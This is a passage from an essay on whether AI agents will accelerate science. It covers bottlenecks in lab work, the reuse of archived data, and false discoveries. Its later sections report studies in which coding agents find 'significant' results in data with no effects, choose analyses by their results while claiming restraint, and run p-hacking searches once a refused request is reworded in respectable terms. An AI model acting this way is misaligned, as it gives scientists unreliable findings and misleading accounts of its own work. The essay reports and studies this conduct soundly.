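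These figures are a rough guide to how much checking scientists do. They don't include scientists who run the code, see that it works and move on, or who look up a number in the original paper, but they do include those who ask for a shorter paragraph. Since writing has the highest rate, some of the follow-ups are probably about style. The team used software to classify the messages to protect the scientists' privacy, so nobody could read them to find out.

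A survey of 251 of the participants bears more directly on premise 2. When asked to choose up to three factors that limit their research, 51.8% chose a lack of time or staff, 43.8% a lack of funding, and 25.5% difficulty in validating or reproducing results. The first answer gives the premise some support, because an agent can do the work of an analyst the lab can't afford. But the question didn't separate a shortage of analysts from a shortage of technicians, whom an agent can't replace. The funding answer is just as ambiguous, since grants pay for both salaries and reagents.

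The participants estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, and about 2.8 times as long for research software. Yet 45.4% of them complained about the time needed to check and correct the output. In the *China Science Daily* article *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 许 (2026) quotes the sceptic Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who says that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. His objection is fairly strong in the participants' case, because they had applied for the plan and then volunteered for a survey about AI.

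### Two laboratories

The biologists Omar Abudayyeh and Jonathan Gootenberg run large genetic screens, in which they switch thousands of genes on or off and measure how cells respond. They are looking for changes that move cells out of senescence, a damaged state linked to ageing, and back towards a youthful one. Google DeepMind's *Fast-tracking genetic leads to reverse cellular aging* names two bottlenecks in this work: deciding which genetic pathways to test and interpreting the resulting data.

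Co-Scientist, the Google DeepMind agent that had matched Penadés's explanation of how bacteria spread resistance, helped with both the choice of genes and the data analysis. It searched tens of thousands of papers and proposed more than 20 candidate genes. The lab tested candidates in cells, and two worked. The agent also took a few days to compare the results of a screen with years of scattered literature, a job that could take a researcher up to six months.

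The six months of analysis are the best evidence for premise 2 in either of these projects. The lab had finished its screen but could not make its next decision until somebody had worked out what the data meant. But faster analysis shortens only one step of a longer cycle. If the screen took three months, to use an illustrative figure, a full round would shrink from nine months to a little over three. That is a large gain, though far smaller than the change from months to days suggests. The lab would then spend nearly all of each round waiting for the screen.

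The Context's *Co-Scientist moved the bottleneck in aging research, it didn't remove it* (2026) points out that the company's account doesn't name the two genes or give effect sizes or sample counts, so outsiders can't try to reproduce the result. It also treats two out of 20-odd candidates as the agent's hit rate, which would be right only if the lab tested them all. Even then, readers would want to know how often genes chosen by an experienced biologist work.

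Other groups also have more candidates than they test. Scientists at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco used an AI model called MaxToki to look for genes involved in the ageing of heart muscle cells. The model flagged dozens, and the scientists picked five to test in the lab, according to the institutes' *New AI Model Predicts How Cells Age*.

The second project is Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse. *Nature* published a paper on it in 2026 alongside one on Co-Scientist. Robin found a possible treatment for the dry form of macular degeneration, one of the main causes of blindness. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman writes that both systems reviewed literature, refined hypotheses and interpreted data in hours, work that would typically take a team weeks or months. Robin also proposed experiments, but people carried them out.

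| Step | Ageing project | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People |
| Reading the literature | Co-Scientist | Robin |
| Proposing candidates | Co-Scientist | Robin |
| Running the experiments | **People** | **People** |
| Interpreting the data | Co-Scientist, with people | Robin |

FutureHouse's head, Sam Rodriques, expects AI to "massively accelerate the pace of science", while Blekhman's title shows that he doesn't expect this soon. The evidence from the two systems fits either view. They removed most of the delay from the steps they took over, but nobody has published a comparison of how many confirmed findings a lab produces in a year with and without them. Robin's treatment remains a candidate until clinical trials show that it helps patients, and those trials will take about as long as they would if a person had thought of it.

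### Fields with data and fields without

In astronomy, genomics and much of social science, telescopes, sequencing machines and statistical offices have already produced more data than researchers have fully analysed. The star-sorting and home-insurance studies done with DiscoveryAgent needed no new measurements. In work like this, analysis can easily be the slowest step. Codreanu told Gamble that researchers in computational fields can go from hypothesis to test entirely on a computer, although they still need computing power, good data and sometimes expensive simulations.

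Mathematics has gone furthest in this direction, because software can check a formal proof. Even there, a backlog has formed at the next step, when mathematicians review the results. Thang Luong, who led work on one of Google DeepMind's mathematical agents, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than they can review them.

Each test in wet-lab biology, which uses real cells, tissues and chemicals, takes a minimum amount of time. Cells divide at their own rate, and mice for a study of old age need time to grow old. The waits are longest in clinical trials. If a trial measures survival after five years, the researchers must wait five years after the last patient joins. Cutting the final analysis from two months to an afternoon would bring the result only about two months sooner.

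Scientists' expectations follow roughly this pattern. In the OpenAI survey, participants imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. In mathematics and statistics, 31% thought AI could bring it within three years, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering. With only 250 answers across all fields, the difference between mathematics and computer science is too small to be meaningful, but engineers' lower expectations probably reflect a real difference. In Google's survey, 30% of respondents in the physical sciences and engineering named experiments and data collection as their main constraint, compared with 24% overall.

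Analysis and experiment can each hold up research within a single field. A geneticist can search archived genomes for a variant that is more common in people with a disease, and analysis may well be the slow part. Showing that the variant causes the disease usually takes experiments. Premise 2 is therefore a fair description of the search but a poor one of the work needed to establish cause.

Scientists can also respond to slow testing by changing their questions. Nearly half of those in Google's survey said AI encouraged them towards safer, more incremental projects, which DeepTech深科技 describes as having plentiful data and clear standards for success. Fewer than three in ten said it made them more willing to take on risky unknowns. If AI does shift research this way, the number of tested hypotheses could rise quickly while those that need difficult experiments remain untested.

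### Choosing experiments better

A lab that can't run more experiments may still be able to choose better ones. Suppose that 2 of 20 candidate genes work and the lab can test one a month. If it tests them in random order, the first success comes after seven months on average. If an agent can narrow the list to five that include both good genes, the average falls to two months, with the same equipment and staff.

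Agents can already narrow a long list of candidates when a computer can score each one. AlphaEvolve, another agent that Google DeepMind describes, starts with a problem written as code and a way to score solutions. It generates many candidate algorithms, keeps the highest scorers and builds the next round from them. It has helped design Google's next generation of AI chips and helped the mathematician Terence Tao solve open problems.

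Algorithms are a favourable place to test whether an agent can choose what to try next, because it gets each score without waiting for anything to grow. In materials science, AlphaEvolve's top-scoring candidates are only leads, since someone still has to make a promising catalyst and measure it. A biologist can run far fewer rounds of experiments, and a failed one may mean only that the cells were contaminated. Success with algorithms is therefore weak evidence that an agent can choose lab experiments well.

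Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. According to Google DeepMind, he chose two drugs from his own knowledge and reading, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and also promoted regeneration. This is encouraging, but five drugs are very few. If the two effective drugs had been assigned at random, both would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

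Someone also has to decide what makes an experiment good. Codreanu told Gamble that AI could score hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value, but that weighing these against one another is the hard part. An agent that favours feasibility will give a lab a high success rate but minor findings.

### Building more capacity

Automated laboratories take the other approach, using robots to handle samples and run measurements, ideally around the clock. Investment in them gives some evidence about the bottleneck that doesn't depend on surveys. Google DeepMind has set up a wet lab inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and lists Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences among the other companies investing in automation. Anthropic has built a biology lab in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to DeepTech深科技. Companies that already have the best agents would have less reason to build labs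 if analysis were the only bottleneck.

Governments are also paying for automated labs. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of them. It also gave Northwestern University $20 million in July 2026 for the DREAM Cloud Lab, where researchers anywhere will be able to request a protein with a particular function. An AI model will design candidates, machines will make and test them, and the model will use the results to design the next ones. The lab aims to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day, which no lab could do by hand.

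Protein experiments suit robots because each protein goes through much the same steps. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments labs can automate are still fairly limited and mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. The equipment can also be prohibitively expensive, and robots that handle materials create safety problems that software doesn't have. The mouse injection by Exin Therapeutics' agent suggests that automating animal work is possible, but doing one operation is much easier than doing hundreds reliably.

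Robots mainly increase how many tests a lab can run at once. They do less to speed up a chain of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. If every experiment needs three weeks of cell growth, a chain of five takes fifteen weeks however many robots the lab owns. An AI agent that chose experiments well enough to make two of the five unnecessary would save six weeks.

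## What existing data can and cannot settle

Testing a hypothesis with existing data doesn't require waiting for cells to grow, because someone has already made the measurements. Premise 3 is that archives contain many answers nobody has extracted. Whether they do depends on what the original experimenters recorded, and extracting the answers depends on how much work it takes an outsider to understand the records.

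### Recordings that few people reuse

Neuroscientists have shared far more data than they have reused. The DANDI archive, a public store of neural recordings, holds more than 1,000 datasets, but The Transmitter's essay on mass-produced science describes their use as relatively limited. This is partly because reusing data takes effort. Even when the files follow a standard format, a newcomer has to work out what every column means, which trials the experimenters discarded, and how the electrodes' clock lines up with the screen's.

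Benjamin Dichter, whose company specialises in open neurophysiology data, adds two more reasons in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience’s open-data revolution is just getting started*. Many researchers don't know which datasets exist, and the field has traditionally valued collecting new data over reusing old data.

Dichter's best example of what they are missing is the work of Jordan Farrell, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford when COVID-19 closed the labs. Farrell was studying two kinds of brief electrical event in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, and needed recordings from several regions at once. The Allen Institute and a lab at University College London had already released some. Using them, Farrell found that one kind of event goes with an inward-looking, planning state and the other with a state of observing the surroundings. The archived recordings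 didn't supply the whole answer, and Farrell also ran targeted experiments once the lab reopened.

The International Brain Laboratory's agent makes this kind of reuse much faster because it can answer a new question in minutes. Good First Issue's *int-brain-lab repositories* describes it as a tool that helps a coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, analyse the consortium's data. Those data include 75,708 well-recorded neurons from across the mouse brain, according to the International Brain Laboratory's *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time*. These are favourable conditions for the agent, since the mice in the map all performed the same task and the consortium curates the data centrally. Most of DANDI's datasets, by contrast, come from labs that each used their own methods.

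### What outsiders have got from Hubble

Astronomers have measured how much reuse a mature archive can support. In *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive*, Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues (2025) searched nearly 40 journals and found more than 37,000 papers that analysed data from MAST, an archive for space telescopes. They counted a paper that used Hubble telescope data as archival if none of its authors were on the team that proposed the observations.

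Archival papers overtook those by the original teams within a decade of Hubble's launch. The study's abstract says that there are now more than three times as many archival papers as original-team papers. Its main text gives a lower ratio, with more than twice as many when wholly and partly archival papers are counted together. Either way, most Hubble papers now use at least some observations that other people requested. Astronomers published 1,072 Hubble papers in 2024, according to STScI's *By the Numbers*, so even the lower ratio implies roughly 700 wholly or partly archival papers a year. One paper drew on 1,652 observing programmes. Outsiders also published results that the original teams had not. When a programme's first paper came more than five years after its data became available, that paper was usually at least partly archival.

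In the latest round covered by the institute's figures for the James Webb telescope, astronomers requested 8.6 times as much money for archival research as was available, and 8.7 times as much observing time. Some of the archival proposals were surely weak, but astronomers clearly have many more plans for old data than they can afford to carry out. If much of the requested money would pay for people's time, cheaper analysis could help a lot.

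We can't expect DANDI to match Hubble's results merely by adding AI agents. MAST's data are science-ready, meaning staff have removed instrumental effects, calibrated the measurements and documented the data's origins. NASA and its partners have paid for this work for decades.

### An agent with a stranger's data

Agents might do some of that preparation themselves. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave two agents the data, code and papers from eight mouse studies. The agents had to convert each dataset into a common format and use it to train a decoder, a program that predicts what the animal is doing from its neural activity. Each agent attempted each dataset three times.

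Every run produced a file in the right format and a working decoder. But Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, passed all the numerical checks in only 5 of its 24 runs, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, in 6. Some failures were harmless, such as using seconds where the reference solution used minutes. Others were serious and hard to spot. In one run, the agent averaged the neural activity over such long intervals that much of its variation disappeared, and the decoder then scored better than the human expert's.

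Two scientists also graded the individual decisions, about 26 per run, and found most of them acceptable. But one bad decision can spoil a dataset. If an agent got each decision right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, only about a quarter of its runs would be error-free. Many of the actual mistakes were about which trials or neurons to keep, or what an ambiguous variable name meant.

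The average score reached 91% with a newer model (Opus 5) and a better prompt, though some runs still contained errors. Zhang and Branson also asked two agents to check the work. When the agents had no expert's solution for comparison, one missed 44% of the mistakes and the other missed 72%. A scientist who reuses data this way still has to review the main choices, but that should take far less time than learning the dataset from scratch.

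### One table, two causal stories

Even perfectly prepared data can leave a question open. In an invented example, an archive of health records covers 2,000 patients, half of whom took a certain drug, and an AI agent tests whether the drug keeps people out of hospital.

| | Took the drug | Didn't take it |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 240 of 800 admitted (30%) | 80 of 200 admitted (40%) |
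| Normal blood pressure | 10 of 200 admitted (5%) | 80 of 800 admitted (10%) |
| All patients | 250 of 1,000 admitted (25%) | 160 of 1,000 admitted (16%) |

Overall, patients who took the drug went into hospital more often than those who didn't. But among patients with high blood pressure, those who took the drug went in less often, and the same was true among patients with normal blood pressure.

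One explanation is that doctors mostly prescribed the drug to people who already had high blood pressure, which puts people in hospital whether or not they take the drug. Blood pressure is then a confounder, something that affects both who gets the treatment and what happens to them, so the fair comparison is between patients with similar blood pressure. Half of the 2,000 patients have high blood pressure, so if everyone took the drug, the expected admission rate would be the average of 30% and 5%, or 17.5%. If nobody took it, the rate would be the average of 40% and 10%, or 25%, so the drug helps.

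Now suppose the clinic measured blood pressure six months after treatment began, and that the drug raises it. Comparing patients with similar blood pressure would then hide the main way the drug does harm. If the two groups were alike at the start, the bottom row is right, and the drug raises admissions from 16% to 25%.

The numbers in the table are the same in both cases. An agent could choose between them if the records gave the date of each measurement, or if a doctor explained how the clinic prescribed the drug. Even then, the patients who took it might have been frailer in some way nobody recorded. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning the drug by chance, so the two groups start out alike on average, including in ways nobody measured.

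Some archived data come from experiments, and these can support causal claims about whatever the experimenters varied. If they showed an animal images in a random order while recording a neuron, a later analyst can study how the choice of image affected the neuron's activity. The same recording may be of little use for studying how hunger affects the neuron, because nobody varied the animal's hunger.

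### What nobody measured or wrote down

If an archive contains a mouse neuron's spikes and the times images were shown, but no record of the mouse's movement, no analysis can fully rule out that running, rather than the image, changed the firing. A good AI agent would point this out. It might also find another lab's recordings that show how much running affects firing in the same brain area, but it can't recover how fast this mouse was running.

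A dataset can lack people as well as variables. UK Biobank holds health information on 500,000 volunteers who were 40 to 69 years old when they joined and tend to be wealthier and healthier than the national average, as YSPH's *UK Biobank* notes. An agent that used their data to estimate how common an illness is in Britain would probably get too low a figure, however carefully it calculated. Analysts can adjust only for differences that UK Biobank recorded, such as income. Comparisons between volunteers often suffer less from this problem.

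Failed experiments, by contrast, are missing because journals seldom publish them. Codon's *AI for Science* cites a Stanford study of 221 survey experiments, in which 62% of those with strong results appeared in a journal, compared with 20% of those with null results. Suppose researchers tested an idea 200 times, and it worked in half of the experiments. At those publication rates, even an AI agent that read every paper would find only 62 successes and 20 failures, and might conclude that the idea works 76% of the time instead of 50%.

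Those failures can be valuable. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe a 2016 study in which a team trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make chemical compounds. When the team tried to make new compounds of the same kind, the conditions the model chose worked better than those chosen by experienced chemists. This supports premise 3, because the answers were in old records, but an agent could have found them only if the lab had kept and shared those records.

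Other laboratory knowledge never gets recorded. In research on solid materials for batteries, Bisht and colleagues write, experienced chemists know which published recipes tend to produce an unwanted second substance, and which measurements reflect the shape of the sample more than the material. Training a model on more papers won't supply this knowledge. Google DeepMind is more hopeful, since scientists can now write some know-how into "skills", short instruction files for agents, and can let agents read old lab notebooks. That should work for anything people can put into words, but an experienced researcher may see that a curve has the wrong shape without being able to explain how.

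### The same data again

Any dataset also limits what can be learned from it, however many agents analyse it. In the earlier example, 20 presentations of an image were usually too few for the coin-toss test to detect a neuron's response. If the archive contains only those 20, a thousand agents may find a more sensitive test, but they will also find more chance patterns. More presentations would help, but someone would have to run another experiment on a mouse to get them. Similarly, a recording of thousands of neurons from one animal provides very little information about how much animals differ.

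Hubble's publication history shows some sign of this limit. The number of papers per year rose steeply until 1998 and more slowly afterwards. Shaw and colleagues cite an earlier study that attributed the change to the production of papers coming into balance with the supply of new observations. If that is right, the archive has been so productive partly because the telescope is still adding observations to it.

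Still, the limits of existing data are a weak objection if few researchers are close to reaching them. Many of DANDI's datasets have barely been used, and combining several adds information that none of them has alone. Old data can also stay useful for a long time. The International Ultraviolet Explorer, a space telescope, shut down in 1996, but papers based on its data still receive almost as many citations a year as they did then, according to STScI's *MAST's Impact* (2026).

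### Chris Anderson and the end of theory

The boldest claim for existing data predates today's AI. In his 2008 essay *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson, the editor-in-chief of *WIRED*, argued that the usual approach of forming a hypothesis, building a model and testing it was becoming obsolete. He argued that with petabytes of data, scientists could let algorithms find the patterns, and that "Correlation is enough". A reply in *EMBO Reports* said that Anderson "doesn't understand much about either science or the scientific method".

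The drug table shows what is wrong with the claim. With two billion patients instead of 2,000, every percentage would be more precise, but both causal explanations would fit just as well. More data of the same kind wouldn't show when the clinic measured blood pressure or how frail the patients were. Somebody also had to decide to measure blood pressure, presumably because they suspected it mattered, so even an analysis without a hypothesis depends on the hypotheses of the people who collected the data.

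Anderson was closer to the truth about prediction. If patients on the drug come in more often, a hospital can use that pattern to predict how many beds it will need, without knowing the reason. The pattern becomes dangerous only when the hospital acts on it by taking people off a drug that may be helping them. Codon similarly distinguishes discovery from engineering, and says that data are already good at speeding up engineering.

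AutoDiscovery, which starts with a dataset and no question, is probably the closest thing yet to what Anderson had in mind. But it produces thousands of hypotheses, and scientists still have to decide which to believe.

### Getting agents to the data

An agent has to find a dataset before analysing it. *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive* introduces a chat assistant that helps researchers explore the archive. *Multi-Agent Discovery and Resource-Aware Autonomous Exploration of Scientific Datasets* (Panta, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches about 1,400 datasets in response to a question in everyday language. Many are too large to download, so the system estimates how much memory a request would need and lowers the resolution to fit. Halving the resolution in each of three dimensions, for example, reduces 32 gigabytes to 4.

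The agent then needs to understand what it has found. DANDI's standard format provides a table for trials, but each lab names its own columns, and a name like "trial_outcome" can mean different things in different labs. This may be why Zhang and Branson saw no clear benefit from standard formats, although eight datasets are too few to be sure. They recommend that labs release working code that loads and analyses the data, since an agent can see from the code how each variable is meant to be used. Labs should also choose clear names, include the processed variables that most people will want, and publish expected totals, such as the number of trials, so agents can check their work. All this takes time, and Google DeepMind argues that funders should pay for it.

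Medical records raise privacy problems that telescope images don't. In April 2026, Caixin reported that health data on UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers had been offered for sale on an Alibaba shopping platform. UK Biobank apologised to the volunteers. In March, it had responded to press reports about researchers accidentally putting participants' de-identified data in online repositories, a mistake that a careless AI agent could easily repeat. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that UK Biobank is now reopening in stages and will check researchers' identities, qualifications and ability to manage data more thoroughly. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) says users are also learning to work on a central platform with rules about what they can take off it.

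Google DeepMind suggests OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on health records, as a model for giving agents access to sensitive data. Researchers write their code using dummy data. The system runs the code on the real records in a secure environment, and the researchers receive only summary results, after a privacy check. An agent could write code in the same way, without the records leaving the secure environment.

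This protection makes the agent's work harder. An agent catches many of its mistakes by looking at the data, and dummy data may not contain the oddities of the real records, such as a hospital that enters weights in pounds. Enough summary results can also reveal private information about individuals. Suppose an agent counts the women in a village who have a certain diagnosis and gets 41. It then repeats the count without anyone born on 3 May 1961 and gets 40. If only one woman in the village was born that day, the two counts reveal her diagnosis. A person might never run both counts, but an agent that runs hundreds of analyses could do so by accident. Rounding counts to the nearest ten would hide the difference in this case, because both results would be 40.

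## False findings when tests become cheap

Premise 3 also requires the answers in existing data to be trustworthy, and a wide search will turn up some chance patterns even if the agent makes no technical mistakes. *Fisher-R1* (2026) gives an example of such a mistake, in which GPT-5.4 identified extreme values in a dataset and then ran a regression that they distorted. The harm from chance patterns depends on how many there are and whether anyone can tell them from real effects.

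### A thousand hypotheses

Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses, and 50 of them are true. With a statistical power of 0.8, the tests detect 40 of the 50. At the usual threshold of 0.05, each of the 950 false hypotheses has a 5% chance of passing, so about 47.5 pass. That makes 87.5 positive findings, and 54% of them are false. This percentage is the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive findings that are false:

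False discovery rate = (1 − π)α ÷ [(1 − π)α + π × power]

Here π is the share of hypotheses that are true, and α is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, a false hypothesis passes at most 5% of the time. More than 5% of findings can still be false, though people often assume otherwise.

The false discovery rate doesn't depend on the number of tests. With 10,000 hypotheses and the same share of true ones, there would be 400 true findings and 475 false ones, so the rate would still be 54%. Easier testing makes the average finding less reliable only if people start testing worse hypotheses, which they may well do. When a test takes a student three months, a lab tries ideas that it has good reason to believe. If half of them are true, 1,000 tests give 400 true findings and 25 false ones, a false discovery rate of 6%. If an agent tests everything because each test takes almost no effort, and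 only 10 in 1,000 hypotheses are true, the rate is 86%.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code data on the behaviour of 100 people and asking for interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, which was that people with more education did fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). That would be fairly good evidence if it came from a single planned test. But even ten unrelated variables form 45 pairs, and if the 45 tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value of 0.019 or lower about 58% of the time.

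Statisticians have several ways to correct for multiple testing. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00005 for 1,000 tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each one, which is its rank divided by the number of tests and multiplied by the false discovery rate the scientist will accept. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, and so does every smaller one.

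Another approach is to retest the positive findings on held-out data, which the agent could not see while searching. The table compares these methods on the same 1,000 hypotheses, assuming all the true effects are equally large.

| Method | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test each at 0.05 | 40 | 47.5 | 54% |
| Positives retested on new data of the same size | 32 | 2.4 | 7% |
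| Dataset split in two, one half held out | 13 | 2.4 | 16% |
| Whole dataset, Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Whole dataset, Bonferroni | 5 | 0.05 | 1% |

The best way to check a finding is to retest it on an equal amount of new data, but someone has to collect that data. If a lab splits its only dataset instead, the power of each test falls to about 51%, so few true effects pass both tests. Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the whole dataset works better than splitting, provided the lab knows about every test the agent ran. If the agent reports only one result out of 1,000, nobody can apply the correction. Testing on held-out data doesn't require knowing how many tests the agent ran, which is the main reason to accept the loss of power.

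Held-out data stop working as a check if the agent keeps reusing them. Suppose that when a false finding fails on the held-out data, the agent adjusts the analysis and tries again, up to ten attempts in all. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, 40% of the false findings would eventually pass. That is 19 false findings, instead of the 2.4 expected with one attempt each. At most 40 true findings would also pass, so about a third of the findings that pass would be false.

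In practice the adjusted versions would be similar to one another, which lowers the figure, but the agent would also learn about the held-out data from each failure. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that repeated use of a dataset can produce spurious results even when every step looks sound.

### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

The 5% in this arithmetic applies when the scientist fixes the analysis before seeing the data. Most questions leave room for choice in the analysis, which statisticians call analytic flexibility. In a 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams used the same soccer records to test whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't. Competent analysts made different decisions about, for instance, whether to adjust for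 a player's position and how to treat a referee who had met the same player many times.

Flexibility in choosing an analysis can produce false findings without any dishonesty. A researcher may run only one analysis but choose it because of how the data look, and would have chosen another if the data had looked different. P-hacking is the more active version, in which a researcher tries analyses until one is significant and reports only that one. *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying the practice, includes simulations with no real effect. In them, picking the best result from several subgroups raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to 21%, and applying twelve such tricks in sequence raises it to 51%.

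Bertran and colleagues gave the soccer data to AI agents, along with data from a programming experiment and a long-running survey of American voters. They used four language models and five sets of instructions, which ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. In nearly 5,000 runs, agents with the same data and question often reached opposite conclusions. The share that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest encouragement than under the sceptical instructions, depending on the dataset. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, some for invented results, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

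In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, each agent received a short paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and was told to analyse the data rigorously, but not to look for support for the belief. It then fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged in later rounds. For example, agents with pro-immigration beliefs more often measured the flow of new arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and less often the number of immigrants already living in a country, which tended to give negative ones. When choosing which model to report, agents on both sides also favoured models that suited their beliefs.

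The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with the same opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any relationship between immigration and welfare attitudes. Yet when experts reviewed summaries of 40 analyses from the study's four questions, for 31 of them, most reviewers found no major error. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so someone who wanted a respectable analysis with a particular conclusion could afford to keep trying.

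Newer agents may be harder to sway in this way. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex on the same immigration question. An anti-immigration prompt changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or their verdicts. The difference from the earlier experiment may come from the AI models or from the task, since the earlier agents had to fit 100 statistical models and then pick one. The newer agents' weakness was in turning estimates into a verdict, and Claude Code's verdict did change when a different prompt pushed it to confirm the hypothesis.

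### Significant results from data with no effects

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated datasets in which every effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. A valid test would produce a significant result 5% of the time.

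The wording encourages this, because an agent that reports no effect hasn't delivered a compelling finding. But scientists do ask for interesting patterns, as Kucharski did. If the agents in the earlier example had a false-positive rate of 54%, they would accept 513 of the 950 false hypotheses and at most 50 true ones, so over 90% of their findings would be false. Retesting each chosen analysis, unchanged, on held-out data would leave about 26 false findings and at most 40 true ones. So one retest is much less reassuring after an unrestricted search than after a planned test.

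Some agents corrected for multiple testing without being asked, but this didn't solve the problem because they chose which tests to correct for after seeing the data. An agent's account of its own restraint was also unreliable. On data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis to report when the result was significant. On a well-known minimum-wage dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues found no general rule for which agents would select analyses by their results, so a scientist can't assume that an agent with a good record on one dataset will do as well on another.

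*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that language models gave different results between runs with the same prompt and settings. A scientist who reruns an agent and keeps the result they like is p-hacking, perhaps without realising it.

The danger is greater when the model also produces the data, for example by labelling thousands of texts as hostile or friendly, because the choice of model and prompt then changes the measurements. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that for 94.4% of hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a significant result.

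### Whether agents p-hack on request

Stanford political economist Andy Hall and a group of PhD students tested what AI agents do when a user directly asks them to p-hack. Their study, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026), used data from four published papers that had found no effect. According to the summary in *p-hacking-skills*, they ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex.

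When the researchers asked outright for significant results, both agents refused and called the request misconduct. The researchers then made the same request in more respectable language, asking for an "upper-bound point estimate" and telling the agents to explore alternative approaches and report the most significant result. Both agents complied, writing loops that ran through combinations of technical choices, such as how much data to include around a cut-off and how to calculate the uncertainty, and ranked the results by significance.

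Hall, in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, calls the agents "surprisingly responsible" but says they were easy to jailbreak (persuade to bypass their safeguards). *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reports that ordinary prompts, and prompts that merely hinted at a desired direction, shifted the results only modestly.

Agents seem to recognise misconduct more easily when it is obvious. In a test from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a supervisor tells Claude Opus 4.7 to change a recorded accuracy from 0.71 to 0.85 because the true figure disagrees with the hypothesis. The model refuses and explains that this would be fabrication. A search through defensible analyses involves no such step, and a scientist can have a good reason to want an upper bound. The documentation for *p-hacking-skills* recommends that the agent run the search, label the result as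 the maximum of a search, list the analyses it tried, and state that the p-value no longer has its usual meaning. This is better than refusing, since the user could write code for the same search in a few minutes.

The loop is also very fast. The package includes a simulated dataset with no effect and 25,920 defensible ways to analyse it. A computer can run them all in about twelve seconds, and 1,268 give significant results. A more casual search, which tries up to 60 analyses in random order and stops at the first significant result, finds one 68% of the time.

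Hall's study used older models, and later ones may recognize an improper request even when it is worded respectably. But Gunsilius and colleagues got high false-positive rates from newer agents without asking for anything improper, so refusing explicit requests probably prevents only a small share of false findings.

### Formulaic papers from a US health survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines thousands of Americans and publishes the results for anyone to use. The data cover hundreds of measurements and many diseases, so researchers can test a great many possible links between them.

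*Explosion of Formulaic Research Articles* (Suchak et al., 2025, *PLOS Biology*) found 341 NHANES papers that followed the same template, reporting the association between a single factor, such as a vitamin level, and a single disease.

| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | about 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

Depression probably has many causes, so a paper that links it to one factor leaves out a lot. Suchak and colleagues corrected 28 of the papers' associations with depression for multiple testing, and only 13 remained significant. Some papers had also used only certain years or age groups without giving a reason, as one would expect if the researchers had chosen the data to suit the result.

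Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI contributed to the growth, but they identified the papers by their design and didn't establish who had used AI. The jump from about 4 papers a year to 33 came in 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of that November, so other causes must have started the surge. Possible causes include software that automatically downloads and formats NHANES data, and paper mills, which sell authorship. Lead authors at Chinese institutions wrote 292 of the 316 papers from 2021 onwards, compared with 2 of the 25 before that, so local pressure to publish may also have contributed.

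AI is a more plausible cause of the later growth. In a September 2025 follow-up preprint, researchers reported more than 400 near-duplicate NHANES papers in 112 journals. They also showed that ChatGPT and Gemini could rewrite published papers well enough to get past plagiarism checks. AI is therefore a likely tool for producing such papers, but how many it wrote is unknown.

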